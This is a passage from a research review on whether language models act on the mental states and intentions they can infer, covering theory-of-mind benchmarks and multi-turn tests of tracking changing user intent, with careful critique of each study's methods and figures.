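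How a prompt labels earlier messages also affects how often a model mentions them. Behnam and colleagues supplied the same ten messages under a heading that called them either retrieved memories or earlier messages from the chat. Replies mentioned the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often under the retrieved memories heading, even when the user's message didn't call for it. Mentioning something the user said weeks ago may seem attentive, but the label caused these extra mentions, not anything the user needed.

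The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to describe a person's personality, habits and ways of thinking after reading the whole history. All three got F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.70 against a reference description. Their descriptions included 86% to 89% of what the reference contained, but only 56% to 59% of what they wrote matched it. Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems inferred more about people than the people had revealed.

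The paper's appendix weakens that conclusion. A model produced the references and people reviewed them, but the software that built them passed on only a limited amount of text, so references for long histories lost many traits. For the four longest histories, the same software had found support for 83% to 94% of the "extra" personality traits before it cut the text. Many of the apparent inventions may therefore be reasonable readings of the person.

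Behnam and colleagues tested how much the right information improves replies by having one model, Gemini 3 Flash, answer the same messages with different context. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how closely it matched a reference reply. The average score was 1.431 with no context, 1.622 with the three preceding messages, and about the same, 1.625, with the ten preceding messages. With ten messages found by keyword search, it was 1.426, no better than with no context. The average was highest, at 1.763, when the model received the messages that the researchers had recorded as relevant. Giving the model these messages is close to giving it the oracle state, except that it still has to work out what they imply.

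The benefit was large where the reply depended on the past. On 167 such messages, swapping the three preceding messages for the recorded ones raised the score by 0.455. This supports the view that a model replies better when it has the right facts about its user, provided the reply depends on them. In the random sample, however, the average gain was only 0.108, and it splits as follows:

average gain = share needing the past × gain there + share not needing it × gain there = 0.004 + 0.104

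About 96% of the improvement therefore came from messages that needed nothing from the past. One likely reason is that a model had written each reference reply from the recorded messages, so another model that saw them could match that reply more closely. The recorded messages also came under a different heading, and the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of the messages. Even if every message that needed the past had gained the full 0.455, the average would have risen by only about 0.015 (0.034 × 0.455). A developer who watched the average score could easily miss that a companion had gone from forgetting what its users told it to using that information well.

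## Whether models act on the mental states they can name

In the companion study, supplying the right facts about a user improved the replies, but a model that infers such facts itself may still fail to act on them. Several research groups have tested for this by asking a model both to name someone's mental state and to do something that depends on it.

The tests come from research on theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally's belief is false. Most children can do this from about the age of four. We assume that a person who can predict Sally's behaviour will also use the prediction, for instance by telling Sally where the marble is. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues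 (2025) argue that we can't assume this of a language model.

### Predicting a partner and playing against one

They call the ability to predict another agent *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to that agent *functional theory of mind*. To measure the first over *n* rounds of a game, they compare the partner's actions, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, with the model's predictions, *â*₁ to *â*ₙ:

literal error = D(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*ₙ))

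Here φ is a way of summarising the actions, which lets the definition also cover the intentions or feelings behind them, and D is a measure of distance. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. The second measure is the model's *regret*:

functional regret = (*r*₁\* − *r*₁) + … + (*r*ₙ\* − *r*ₙ)

In each round, *r* is the number of points the model earns, and *r*\* is the number it would have earned with the best response to this partner.

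The simplest experiment is a game of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Once a player notices the pattern, it should win every round. A player that picks moves at random averages 0 points, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1 point per round.

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, hardly better than random play. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the move that beats the predicted one. When a prediction is wrong, this player falls 1 point short of a win if it ties and 2 points short if it loses, or 1.5 on average if both are equally common. With 3.2% of predictions wrong, the regret would be about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048.

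| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Choosing all three moves equally often gives up nearly all the points available against a partner who never changes. A game theorist might still defend Llama's play, because this is the equilibrium strategy for the game and no opponent can exploit it.

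The last row shows the opposite pattern. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, played far better than it could have by relying on its own predictions. It predicted worse than Llama but played better, which different amounts of a single ability can't easily explain. However, the researchers prompted the two models differently, and the prompt can strongly affect both scores. When they had Mixtral reason step by step instead of answering directly, its predictions fell from 59.6% correct to 33.5%, about what guessing would give, while its regret improved from 0.881 to 0.648.

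The DeepSeek model also didn't play consistently well against partners that responded to its moves. It did very well in one game but badly in two others. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, it predicted such a partner's moves correctly 88.9% of the time but had a regret of 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the simple learning program.

These failures may have little to do with minds. Riemer and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 70B the oracle state, the move its partner was about to make, so it only had to pick the move that beats it. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, still well above the learning program's 0.083. Regret fell further to 0.153 when the researchers stressed in the prompt that the model should maximise its points, and to 0.103 when they also deleted the payoff table. Since the model played better with less information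 in its prompt, it probably has trouble handling long prompts, and the researchers draw a similar conclusion.

The learning program succeeds without any concept of a partner's beliefs or wishes. It only records which moves have worked. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what it achieves and don't require an internal model of the partner. Low regret is therefore evidence that a player has adapted to its partner, but it doesn't establish that the player models the partner's mind.

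### What a shopper knows about mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, avoid long games by using stories of two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

1. *Awareness.* Is Mary likely to know about the mould? She isn't, because she can't see into the can.
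2. *Next action.* Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay.
3. *Judgement.* Mary paid. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

The first question asks for a state report. The others don't mention what Mary knows, so the model has to infer this and use it. By Riemer and colleagues' definitions, the second question would still test literal theory of mind, since the model predicts Mary's behaviour and doesn't have to act itself. Gu and colleagues call such prediction applied theory of mind, and it counts as state use here.

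Language models wrote 3,600 stories set in places such as shops, schools and hospitals, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human reviewers approved. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might remind a model to consider what a character knows. The researchers tested 21 models, of which these are six:

| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
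| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 predicted the wrong action in 35.6% of stories but answered the awareness question incorrectly in only 1.5%. Because both questions were about the same stories, in at least 34.1% of them it correctly answered that the character didn't know something but predicted that the character would act as if they did. In the models tested with a reminder of their own answer about awareness, the reminder corrected many failures of this kind.

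Claude 3 Opus scored 9.6% on judgement, where guessing would give 50%, so it consistently chose the wrong answer. One likely reason is that models answer from what the reader knows, even when the character doesn't know it. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It made the same mistake when asked to think step by step. It reasoned that the snake made the toolbox dangerous, but never considered that the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

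Part of the gap could also have a simpler explanation. In every story, the main character is unaware of the crucial fact, so a model that always answers "no" to the awareness question would score 100% on it, and one that always finds fault with people's behaviour would score 0% on judgement. GPT-3.5 evidently didn't answer "no" by habit, but the test can't show whether the stronger models inferred their answers or gave them out of habit. Distinguishing the two would require matching stories in which the character does know the fact, such as one where Mary opens the can first. A model that tracks her knowledge should then change all three answers.

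"Reasonable" is ambiguous too. An answer of "not reasonable" might mean that buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea, whatever Mary knew. The question about her next action doesn't have this ambiguity, so it gives better evidence of a gap, but the results still depend on the setting. In stories about healthcare products, models did almost as well on actions as on awareness, perhaps because safety training makes them careful about health. In several other settings, they did much worse on actions. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than models did.

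### Choosing a continuation from the states alone

The largest gap appears in *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which uses transcripts of real conversations in which people give counselling, offer emotional support, or try to persuade someone to give to charity. In the first task, a model reads an excerpt and picks one of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the second, it receives descriptions of all six states without the excerpt and picks the real continuation from four candidates. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on both tasks.

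Of the 14 models tested, 11 averaged more than 80% on the first task. Most then scored near or below chance on the second. GPT-5 fell from 93–95% to 15–17%, and DeepSeek V3 from 97–99% to 10–12%, depending on the type of conversation. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception and averaged about 83% on the second task. Google withdrew that model in March 2026 and has since released several stronger ones.

Yadav and colleagues withheld the dialogue so that a model couldn't find the right continuation by matching its topic or wording. This makes the task unlike a conversation, where the earlier messages remain available. On a sample of 100 items, they restored the context in stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% with the mental states alone, 42.9% with a short summary added, and 65.0% with the full dialogue. Missing context therefore explains much of Gemini's failure. It explains less of the failure of GPT-5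 and Mistral 24B, which scored 22.5% and 15.8% with the full dialogue. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these two models cannot reason from the states.

But scores below chance suggest that something about the wrong options leads models to choose them. People always wrote the right continuation, while GPT-4o wrote the three wrong ones. A model that tends to choose the polished style of another model would do worse than guessing, however well it understood the speaker. In the first task, GPT-4o wrote all four options, so this tendency wouldn't affect scores. The paper acknowledges that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain.

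Some items are also hard to answer from the mental states. In one, a person wants to stop an ex-partner from making contact and intends to consider blocking them. In the real continuation, the supporter suggests a formal letter asking the ex to stop, and the person calls this an excellent idea. In the other three, the supporter suggests keeping a record of incidents, seeking professional help, or trying support groups. The letter arguably fits best because it confronts the ex directly, but none of the four continuations involves blocking, so the stated intention doesn't identify the right answer.

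The human checkers also found such items difficult. Their agreement scores were 0.24 to 0.37 for the real continuations and 0.57 to 0.92 for the invented ones. Yadav and colleagues dropped the items on which the checkers didn't reach agreement, which left 136 of the 400 counselling items.

As evidence that the remaining items have clear answers, they report that a professional counsellor got 20 out of 20. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 83% to 100%. All 20 came from motivational interviewing, the counsellor's speciality, so knowing how such sessions usually go may have helped. A co-author experienced in assessing these dialogues scored 80% on the same items, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The counsellor's result shows that an expert can solve these items, but one perfect score is weak evidence of a general gap between people and models.

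Ordinary participants scored 24% to 32% on the first task, about the same as guessing, and their mistakes clustered on the same wrong options. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the material. These participants didn't attempt the second task, so we can't use human scores to judge whether it is harder than the first.

Another of their experiments suggests that models use the states more than the main scores imply. The researchers replaced the states with ones that contradicted every continuation and added "none of the above" as an option. Mistral 24B chose that option for 81% to 98% of these items, but for at most 1% when the original states were kept and a right answer was available. It could therefore use the states to tell when none of the options fitted, yet it got only 5% to 8% of the main items right, where it had to choose between four similar and fairly plausible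 conversations.

Gemini 3 Pro's high score may also have had more than one cause. One of its published reasoning traces includes the remark that the listed states in datasets like this are usually an interpretation of the correct segment, and Gemini searched for the option that matched them. Giving Gemini's traces to Mistral 24B, with references to the answer options masked, raised Mistral's score from 6% to 60%, while GPT-5's traces raised it only to 7%. Gemini's reasoning was more useful to Mistral, but at least one trace quotes words from the continuation it supports, which would help a weaker model find the answer without following the argument.

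### Sharing a house with few messages

Of the tests described so far, only the games required a model to act. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of models in a simulated house, where they had to move objects and open or close furniture. Each model could enter only some rooms, had private information, and could send only a few messages.

The researchers use an operator *K* to describe what an agent knows. If φ stands for "the bowl is on the table", then *K*_B(φ) means agent B knows it, and *K*_A(*K*_B(φ)) means A knows that B knows it. B can learn φ by seeing the bowl or getting a message about it. The team completes the task if every object ends up in the required condition. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what its teammates know, such as what a partner would report about a cabinet.

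Seven models attempted each task three times. On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but on average they answered the belief questions correctly in 45.0% of attempts. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first requires success in all three attempts and the second is an average over single attempts. The table uses the same standard for both, with means across the seven models calculated from the published scores.

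| Task set | Score | Completed the task | Answered the belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average attempt | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Standard | All three attempts | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Hard | Average attempt | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Hard | All three attempts | 0.0% | 16.4% |

The gap remains on the hard set, but there is no gap on average on the standard set, where some models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. Gemini Pro, for example, completed 39.2% of standard tasks and got the belief questions right in 27.5% of attempts. o3 did worse at acting, completing 12.5% of tasks and getting the belief questions right in 34.2% of attempts. The averages include three models whose missing runs counted as failures.

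The score of zero for succeeding three times in a row on the hard set adds little information beyond the low averages. The best average on that set was 8.3%, and a model with the same 8.3% chance of completing every task would succeed three times in a row on about one task in 1,750. The overall scores for repeated success are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each set had about 40 tasks, although the paper describes sets of 150.

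The way Juneja and colleagues built the tasks helps explain why the gap appears only on the hard set. A program wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard one. The researchers then kept a task only if a model failed it under normal conditions and completed it when every agent had all the private information. This selected for difficulty in acting, not for difficulty in answering questions about beliefs. The belief questions were easier in the hard set, where the average score was 45.0%, compared with 19.1% in the standard set.

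The check with full information shows that the agents could find and move the objects, but it doesn't isolate the use of beliefs. Sharing all the private information gives each agent the facts it needs, such as the right cabinet for an object, and also removes the need to ask for them or pass them on. An agent that fails without those facts may know what its partners lack but be bad at planning its messages.

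In one failed task, an agent had information about which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but spent 15 turns on other jobs before sharing it. A partner had guessed the wrong cabinet and sent a third agent there with the frame. By the time the message arrived, the third agent had no messages left and the episode was almost over. A manual review of 40 failures classed 37 as breakdowns of this general kind, including messages sent to agents that couldn't receive them and requests to partners that weren't allowed into the room.

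This agent may never have considered what its partners knew about the cabinet, or it may have known and given it too little priority. We can't tell which from the belief questions, because the agents answer them only after the task is over, and an agent that answers correctly then may not have known the answer when it acted. The questions also cover only the facts named in the *K* goals, which may not include the one the team's success depended on.

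A study of real software agents suggests caution about such classifications. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) examined 242 records that earlier researchers had labelled as coordination failures. They could turn only 39 into a clear question about what a partner knew or intended and what the other agent should have done about it. Many of the rest involved other problems or had no identifiable partner state.

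### Making the two halves equally hard

Acting on a mental state usually takes an extra step beyond inferring it, so a model can score lower on acting even if it always uses the state it inferred. Suppose a model infers the state correctly 95% of the time and always takes it into account, but choosing an action also requires planning, which it gets right 60% of the time. If a wrong state always leads to a wrong action, the model will score 95% on reporting the state and 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% on acting, and the 38-point gap will come entirely from planning errors.

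An experimenter can measure the extra step by giving the model the oracle state. In this example, the model would then choose correctly 60% of the time, so having to infer the state lowers its accuracy by only 3 percentage points. This control shows how much of the loss remains when the model has the state, but not why. The Llama model that had its partner's next move and still lost points might not have used the move, or might have failed to work out what beats it.

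A further control would test the same reasoning step without involving a mind. In the supermarket story, the question could be whether a till that reads only barcodes will charge for the mouldy crisps. Information about the mould reaches neither Mary nor the till. If a model is right about the till but wrong about Mary, its difficulty is with reasoning about people. If it is wrong about both, it has trouble reasoning about missing information in general, and the result is weak evidence about theory of mind.

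The rest of the comparison should be as even as possible:

- Both questions should draw on the same information at the same point in the story or task. They should also use the same number of options, written by the same source.
- The state should vary, so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. The right action should vary with it, and ignoring the state should carry a clear cost.
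- Nobody should select items because models fail one half of them. If some selection is unavoidable, the researchers should report results on fresh items.
- People should attempt both halves, in numbers large enough to show whether one is harder. Juneja and colleagues recount an experiment in which adults knew what a partner could see but, under mental load, still interpreted things from their own point of view. Some gap between knowing and using is therefore normal in people too.

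With these controls, the most informative figure would be how often the model acts correctly when it has just reported the state correctly. An experimenter could compare this rate with the same model's rate on the barcode version of those items. If the model said that Mary couldn't know about the mould but still did much worse with her than with the till, a difference in difficulty would no longer be a good explanation.

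## Whether models keep up when the user's intent changes

In most theory-of-mind tests, the mental state the model has to infer stays the same while the model answers. But people who use chat assistants add details, correct themselves and move on to new tasks, so an assistant has to keep updating its account of what they want.

### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) began with users who want the same thing throughout but reveal it gradually. They took instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in value in separate messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed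 at most one piece per turn.

Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording of the instruction explains little of the drop.

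The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. They define *aptitude* as the 90th-percentile score, roughly how well a model does on a good run, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 points to 71, and the 10th percentile from 70 to 20.

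This suggests that the models can usually solve the split problem but often go wrong along the way. However, the result depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model goes from ten correct runs out of ten to five, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A halved success rate therefore counts purely as a loss of reliability.

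Laban and colleagues think models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their own first attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the last part of this explanation in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They first repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the drop varied with the model and the task. A model that did better with the whole instruction didn't necessarily do better with the split version. They then replayed the split conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the earlier replies seem to do little harm overall. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model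 can search for documents.

### Conversations that end at the original problem

In those tests, a model only has to add each new piece of information to what it already has. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied users who also change what they want. They describe the user's intent at turn *t* as

*I*ₜ = (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Here *f* is the task, *C* is the set of conditions on it, *R* contains the conditions the user has revealed so far, and *y* is the right answer. The intent can develop in three ways:

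- *Reveal.* A user who has asked for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan. *R* grows, but the task and its conditions stay the same.
- *Revision.* The user changes New York to Brooklyn, so a value in *C* changes.
- *Switch.* The user stops looking for a restaurant and asks to book a table. *f* changes, but conditions such as the location carry over.

Normally, someone would have to work out a new right answer for every such conversation. Tack and colleagues avoid this by building each conversation backwards:

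1. GPT 5.1 extracts the task and its conditions from a test problem with a known answer. These become the user's intent at the last turn.
2. To create a revision, the model invents a wrong value for one condition. The user gives this value early on and later corrects it.
3. To create a switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some conditions with the real one.
4. A program puts the changes in order, so that each wrong value comes before its correction and each invented task comes before the real one. It then writes most of the messages from templates, with openings such as "Wait, I need to correct that".

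By the last turn, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the original checker can mark the final answer. It doesn't mark the earlier replies. GPT 5.1 also checked that the conditions invented for earlier tasks didn't affect the final answer.

The main test had six changes over seven turns, two of each kind. The table shows how often five of the nine models answered correctly, first on the original problem and then at the end of the conversation.

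| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

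GPT 5.5 solved almost every maths problem when given the whole problem at once, but got about a fifth wrong after six changes. All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

The software results are harder to interpret. The test had only 50 problems, so Gemini's two-point drop amounts to one problem. DeepSeek's score didn't change, but the researchers allowed it 200 tool calls per turn instead of the usual 100 because it often reached the limit. GPT 5.1 fell to zero because it used up its 100 calls, nearly all of them on searching and reading files, so it would have failed even if it knew what the user wanted.

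On maths, switches lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% after two reveals, 97.0% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. Database queries showed the same pattern, with scores of 76%, 77% and 65%. Web research did not show this pattern, as two reveals alone lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than all six changes caused together. Chance may explain part of this, since the test had only 100 problems.

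After a switch, a model has to work out which earlier conditions still apply. In one database conversation, the user writes, "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count," without repeating that the customers should be women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. Models did even worse when further reveals or revisions followed the switch, so that they had to combine conditions from before and after it. Tack and colleagues report no human scores, so we don't know how often a careful reader would also misjudge which conditions carry over.

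### More turns with the same intent

A conversation with more changes is also longer, and the length alone might confuse a model. To separate the two, the researchers added turns in which the user repeated a message without changing anything. These are GPT 5.1's results on maths:

| Conversation | Turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1 | 98.0% |
| One change of each kind | 4 | 87.0% |
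| One change of each kind, plus three repeats | 7 | 87.5% |
| Two changes of each kind | 7 | 82.0% |

Three extra turns lowered the score when they contained changes, but not when they repeated an earlier message. Scores on the two seven-turn conversations differed by 5.5 points, or 11 of the 200 problems. Repeating a message may also remind the model of the request, which could hide some harm from the extra length. Letting GPT 5.1 reason before each reply didn't help with the changes, as it scored 82.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without.

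### Losing track of the intent or failing to use it

A model that gives a wrong final answer may have lost track of what the user wants, or it may have tracked this correctly but failed to use it in the answer. Tack and colleagues examined these possibilities in two separate tests.

In the first, they asked GPT 5.1 at the end of every turn what the user currently wanted, and another model judged whether its reports were right. After one change, the reports were right 99% of the time for a reveal, 98% for a revision and 89% for a switch. The table compares the reports after two changes with GPT 5.1's final answers in the same kind of conversation.

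| Two changes of one kind | Correct state reports | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals | 98% | 97.0% |
| Revisions | 96% | 96.5% |
| Switches | 82% | 87.0% |

After reveals and revisions, GPT 5.1 nearly always reported the user's intent correctly, and its answers were nearly always correct. Both scores fell after switches, as we would expect if losing track of the task caused the wrong answers. But the paper doesn't report whether the wrong answers came from the same conversations as the wrong reports. After switches, the answers were right more often than the reports. If both figures describe the last turn of the same conversations, in at least 5% of them the model answered correctly after misreporting the intent. In those cases, the judge may have been strict, or the report may have left out a detail that didn't affect the answer.

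The second test supplied the oracle state by ending every message after the first with a reminder of the current task and all the conditions that applied to it. In the Sokolov example, the reminder gave the task, which was to count customers, and the three conditions. With these reminders, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after switches rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% on the original problems.

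The switches had therefore lowered the score by 15 points, and the reminders recovered 10 of them. The remaining gap suggests that GPT 5.5 sometimes did worse than in a fresh conversation even when it had the right information about what the user wanted, perhaps because the earlier requests interfered with its answers. The gap is only five problems, but the score also stayed below 80% with every other combination of changes.

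Better tracking may not account for all 10 recovered points. A reminder also puts scattered conditions next to the question, which could help even a model that had already tracked them. Tack and colleagues tried a weaker reminder, an instruction to list the relevant conditions before answering. It contained no information about the user but still raised scores, so GPT 5.5 could recover some of the conditions without having them restated. In Laban and colleagues' split conversations, repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn likewise recovered only part of the loss.

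We can't combine the two tests into one account of where the errors come from, because the first used GPT 5.1 on maths and the second used GPT 5.5 on database queries. GPT 5.1 often lost track of the user's intent after switches, but we don't know how much the oracle state would have helped it. We also don't know how often GPT 5.5, which did better with the oracle state, would have reported the intent correctly.

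### Ideas that the user rejects

Users also suggest changes and then decide against them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with 414 tasks adapted from Laban and colleagues' collection. In one, a chef buys four bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the user wants to know the total cost. Once the user has mentioned the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

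- The user gives the remaining details, and the answer is $300.
- The user first asks two questions about the number of bags without changing it. The answer is still $300.
- The user suggests two bags instead of four, then says to ignore the suggestion. The answer is still $300.
- The user makes the same suggestion and accepts it, so the answer becomes $150.

The table gives mean scores for eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The means for each kind of task are calculated from the published scores.

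| Task | One message | Several messages | With neutral questions | With a rejected change | With an accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 93.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Code | 86.9% | 74.8% | 62.8% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| Database queries | 91.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Tool calls | 94.8% | 45.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| All tasks | 91.7% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 47.4% | 49.9% |

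Spreading the task over several messages lowered the overall score the most, by about 40%, which is close to the drop that Laban and colleagues found with older models. Part of the drop may come from the set-up, because seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on database queries even though their general ability varies widely. The simulated user is probably not the cause, since 98.6% of its messages conveyed the intended details in a manual check.

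A rejected change lowered the overall score by a further 8 points, even though the task stayed the same. The maths results are the clearest evidence that the rejected idea itself caused errors, because a rejected change lowered the maths score by 11 points, compared with 2 for neutral questions. On code, neutral questions lowered the score slightly more than a rejected change did, so any interruption may be enough to cause errors.

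This difference between tasks may also explain an apparent conflict with Tack and colleagues, who found that extra turns did no harm. Their control used only maths, and neutral questions also did little harm on maths in this study. About two-thirds of the overall loss from neutral questions came from code.

Chen and colleagues call the problem *mentioned-as-in-effect confusion*, where a model treats something the user has mentioned as a current requirement. In one conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus, then rejects it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and gave the difference in their earnings over 20 tasks as $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another problem. It still calculated a car payment as 20% of a pay cheque after the user had raised it to 21%.

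To see how common such errors are, Chen and colleagues examined the cases where a model succeeded without the suggestion but failed with it. The final reply contained the rejected content in 59.6% of these cases after a rejection, and the old requirement in 31.0% after an accepted change. These figures may overstate the confusion, because the check also counted explanations and code comments, where a reply can mention a value without using it. They don't report how often correct replies contain the same content.

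When the researchers put the task, the suggestion and the rejection into a single message, the mean score still fell from 91.7% to 84.2%. This drop was about as large as in the longer conversations, so forgetting over several turns can't be the whole explanation. Repeated suggestions made the drop larger. In four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four rejected suggestions, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

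On maths problems spread over several messages, a rejected change lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 76.7% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5's stayed at about 65%. Both groups of researchers also found that training on such conversations can reduce the errors.

### Answers that fit an earlier goal

In all the conversations so far, the user announces each change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who often don't. The user's first request may leave something out or contain a mistake, and the user's goal may then change without an announcement. From that point, the user answers questions according to the new goal. The agent can ask questions or propose a solution, but the user starts with only about 10 points of patience. Each question uses 2 points, and each rejected proposal uses 4.

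The researchers measured how often agents failed by pursuing an old goal. They took the failures that followed a change in the right answer, and checked whether the agent's final answer would have satisfied the previous goal:

staleness = failures whose answer fits the previous goal / all failures after a change

Staleness is the share of failures after a change in which the model correctly met the user's old goal. Across five models and three ways of handling questions, it was 6% to 11% in a simulated online shop and 32% to 57% in airline customer service. In retail customer service, it was above 60% in all but one of the 15 combinations.

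An agent can perform better even as its staleness rises. When GPT-5.5 could ask questions in the retail test, its staleness rose from 62% to 83%, but its failure rate after a change fell from 73% to 45%. Multiplying the two figures shows that the share of all such conversations ending with an outdated answer fell from about 45% to 37%. Asking questions prevented many other failures, so outdated answers made up a larger share of those that remained.

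Staleness also counts some failures that no agent could have avoided. When an agent proposes a solution, any change that is due takes effect before the checker marks it, so a solution that fits everything the user has said can fail because the goal has just changed. The agent can try again if the user still has patience, but not after a final submission. In Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, the user had stated the current requirement, so using an old one was clearly the model's mistake.

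Similar misunderstandings occur outside simulations. Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. Of the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some gap between what the user asked for and what the user wanted. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings than matched sessions without such a gap. The 23.7% includes requests that were unclear from the start, so it doesn't show how often users changed their minds.

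In the simulations, an agent also sometimes succeeded without learning everything the user wanted. In the retail test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could ask questions freely. Among conversations with hidden requirements, when goals stayed fixed, it learned every requirement and succeeded in 69.9%, and succeeded without learning them all in another 12.6%. When goals could change, the figures were 31.3% and 32.2%, so about half of its successes came without learning the full goal. A correct result was therefore much weaker evidence that the agent had kept up with the user.

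## Whether a wrong output means the state is missing inside

A model that has recognised the user's state can still give a wrong reply, either because it loses track of the state or because it fails to use it. The reply alone doesn't show which happened.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) presents two hypotheses about why models fail at theory of mind. The *capacity-limitation hypothesis* is that a model lacks some of the reasoning it needs to predict behaviour from a mental state it has recognised. The *latent-competence hypothesis* is that it has the relevant social knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently under ordinary conditions. To compare them, the researchers gave failing models various kinds of help and measured how much of the failure went away.

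### Helping a model that fails

One of their tests was SimpleToM, the set of stories in which a character doesn't know a crucial fact, such as that the crisps are mouldy. Without help, Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's ignorance 99.4% of the time. It predicted the character's next action correctly in only 28.9% of stories, and judged the action correctly in 26.2%. The researchers then tried three kinds of help:

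- *A reminder.* The model answers the question about awareness, and the researchers put that question and the model's own answer into the prompt for the next one.
- *A worked example.* The prompt includes another story of the same type, with a question about what the character will do and the right answer.
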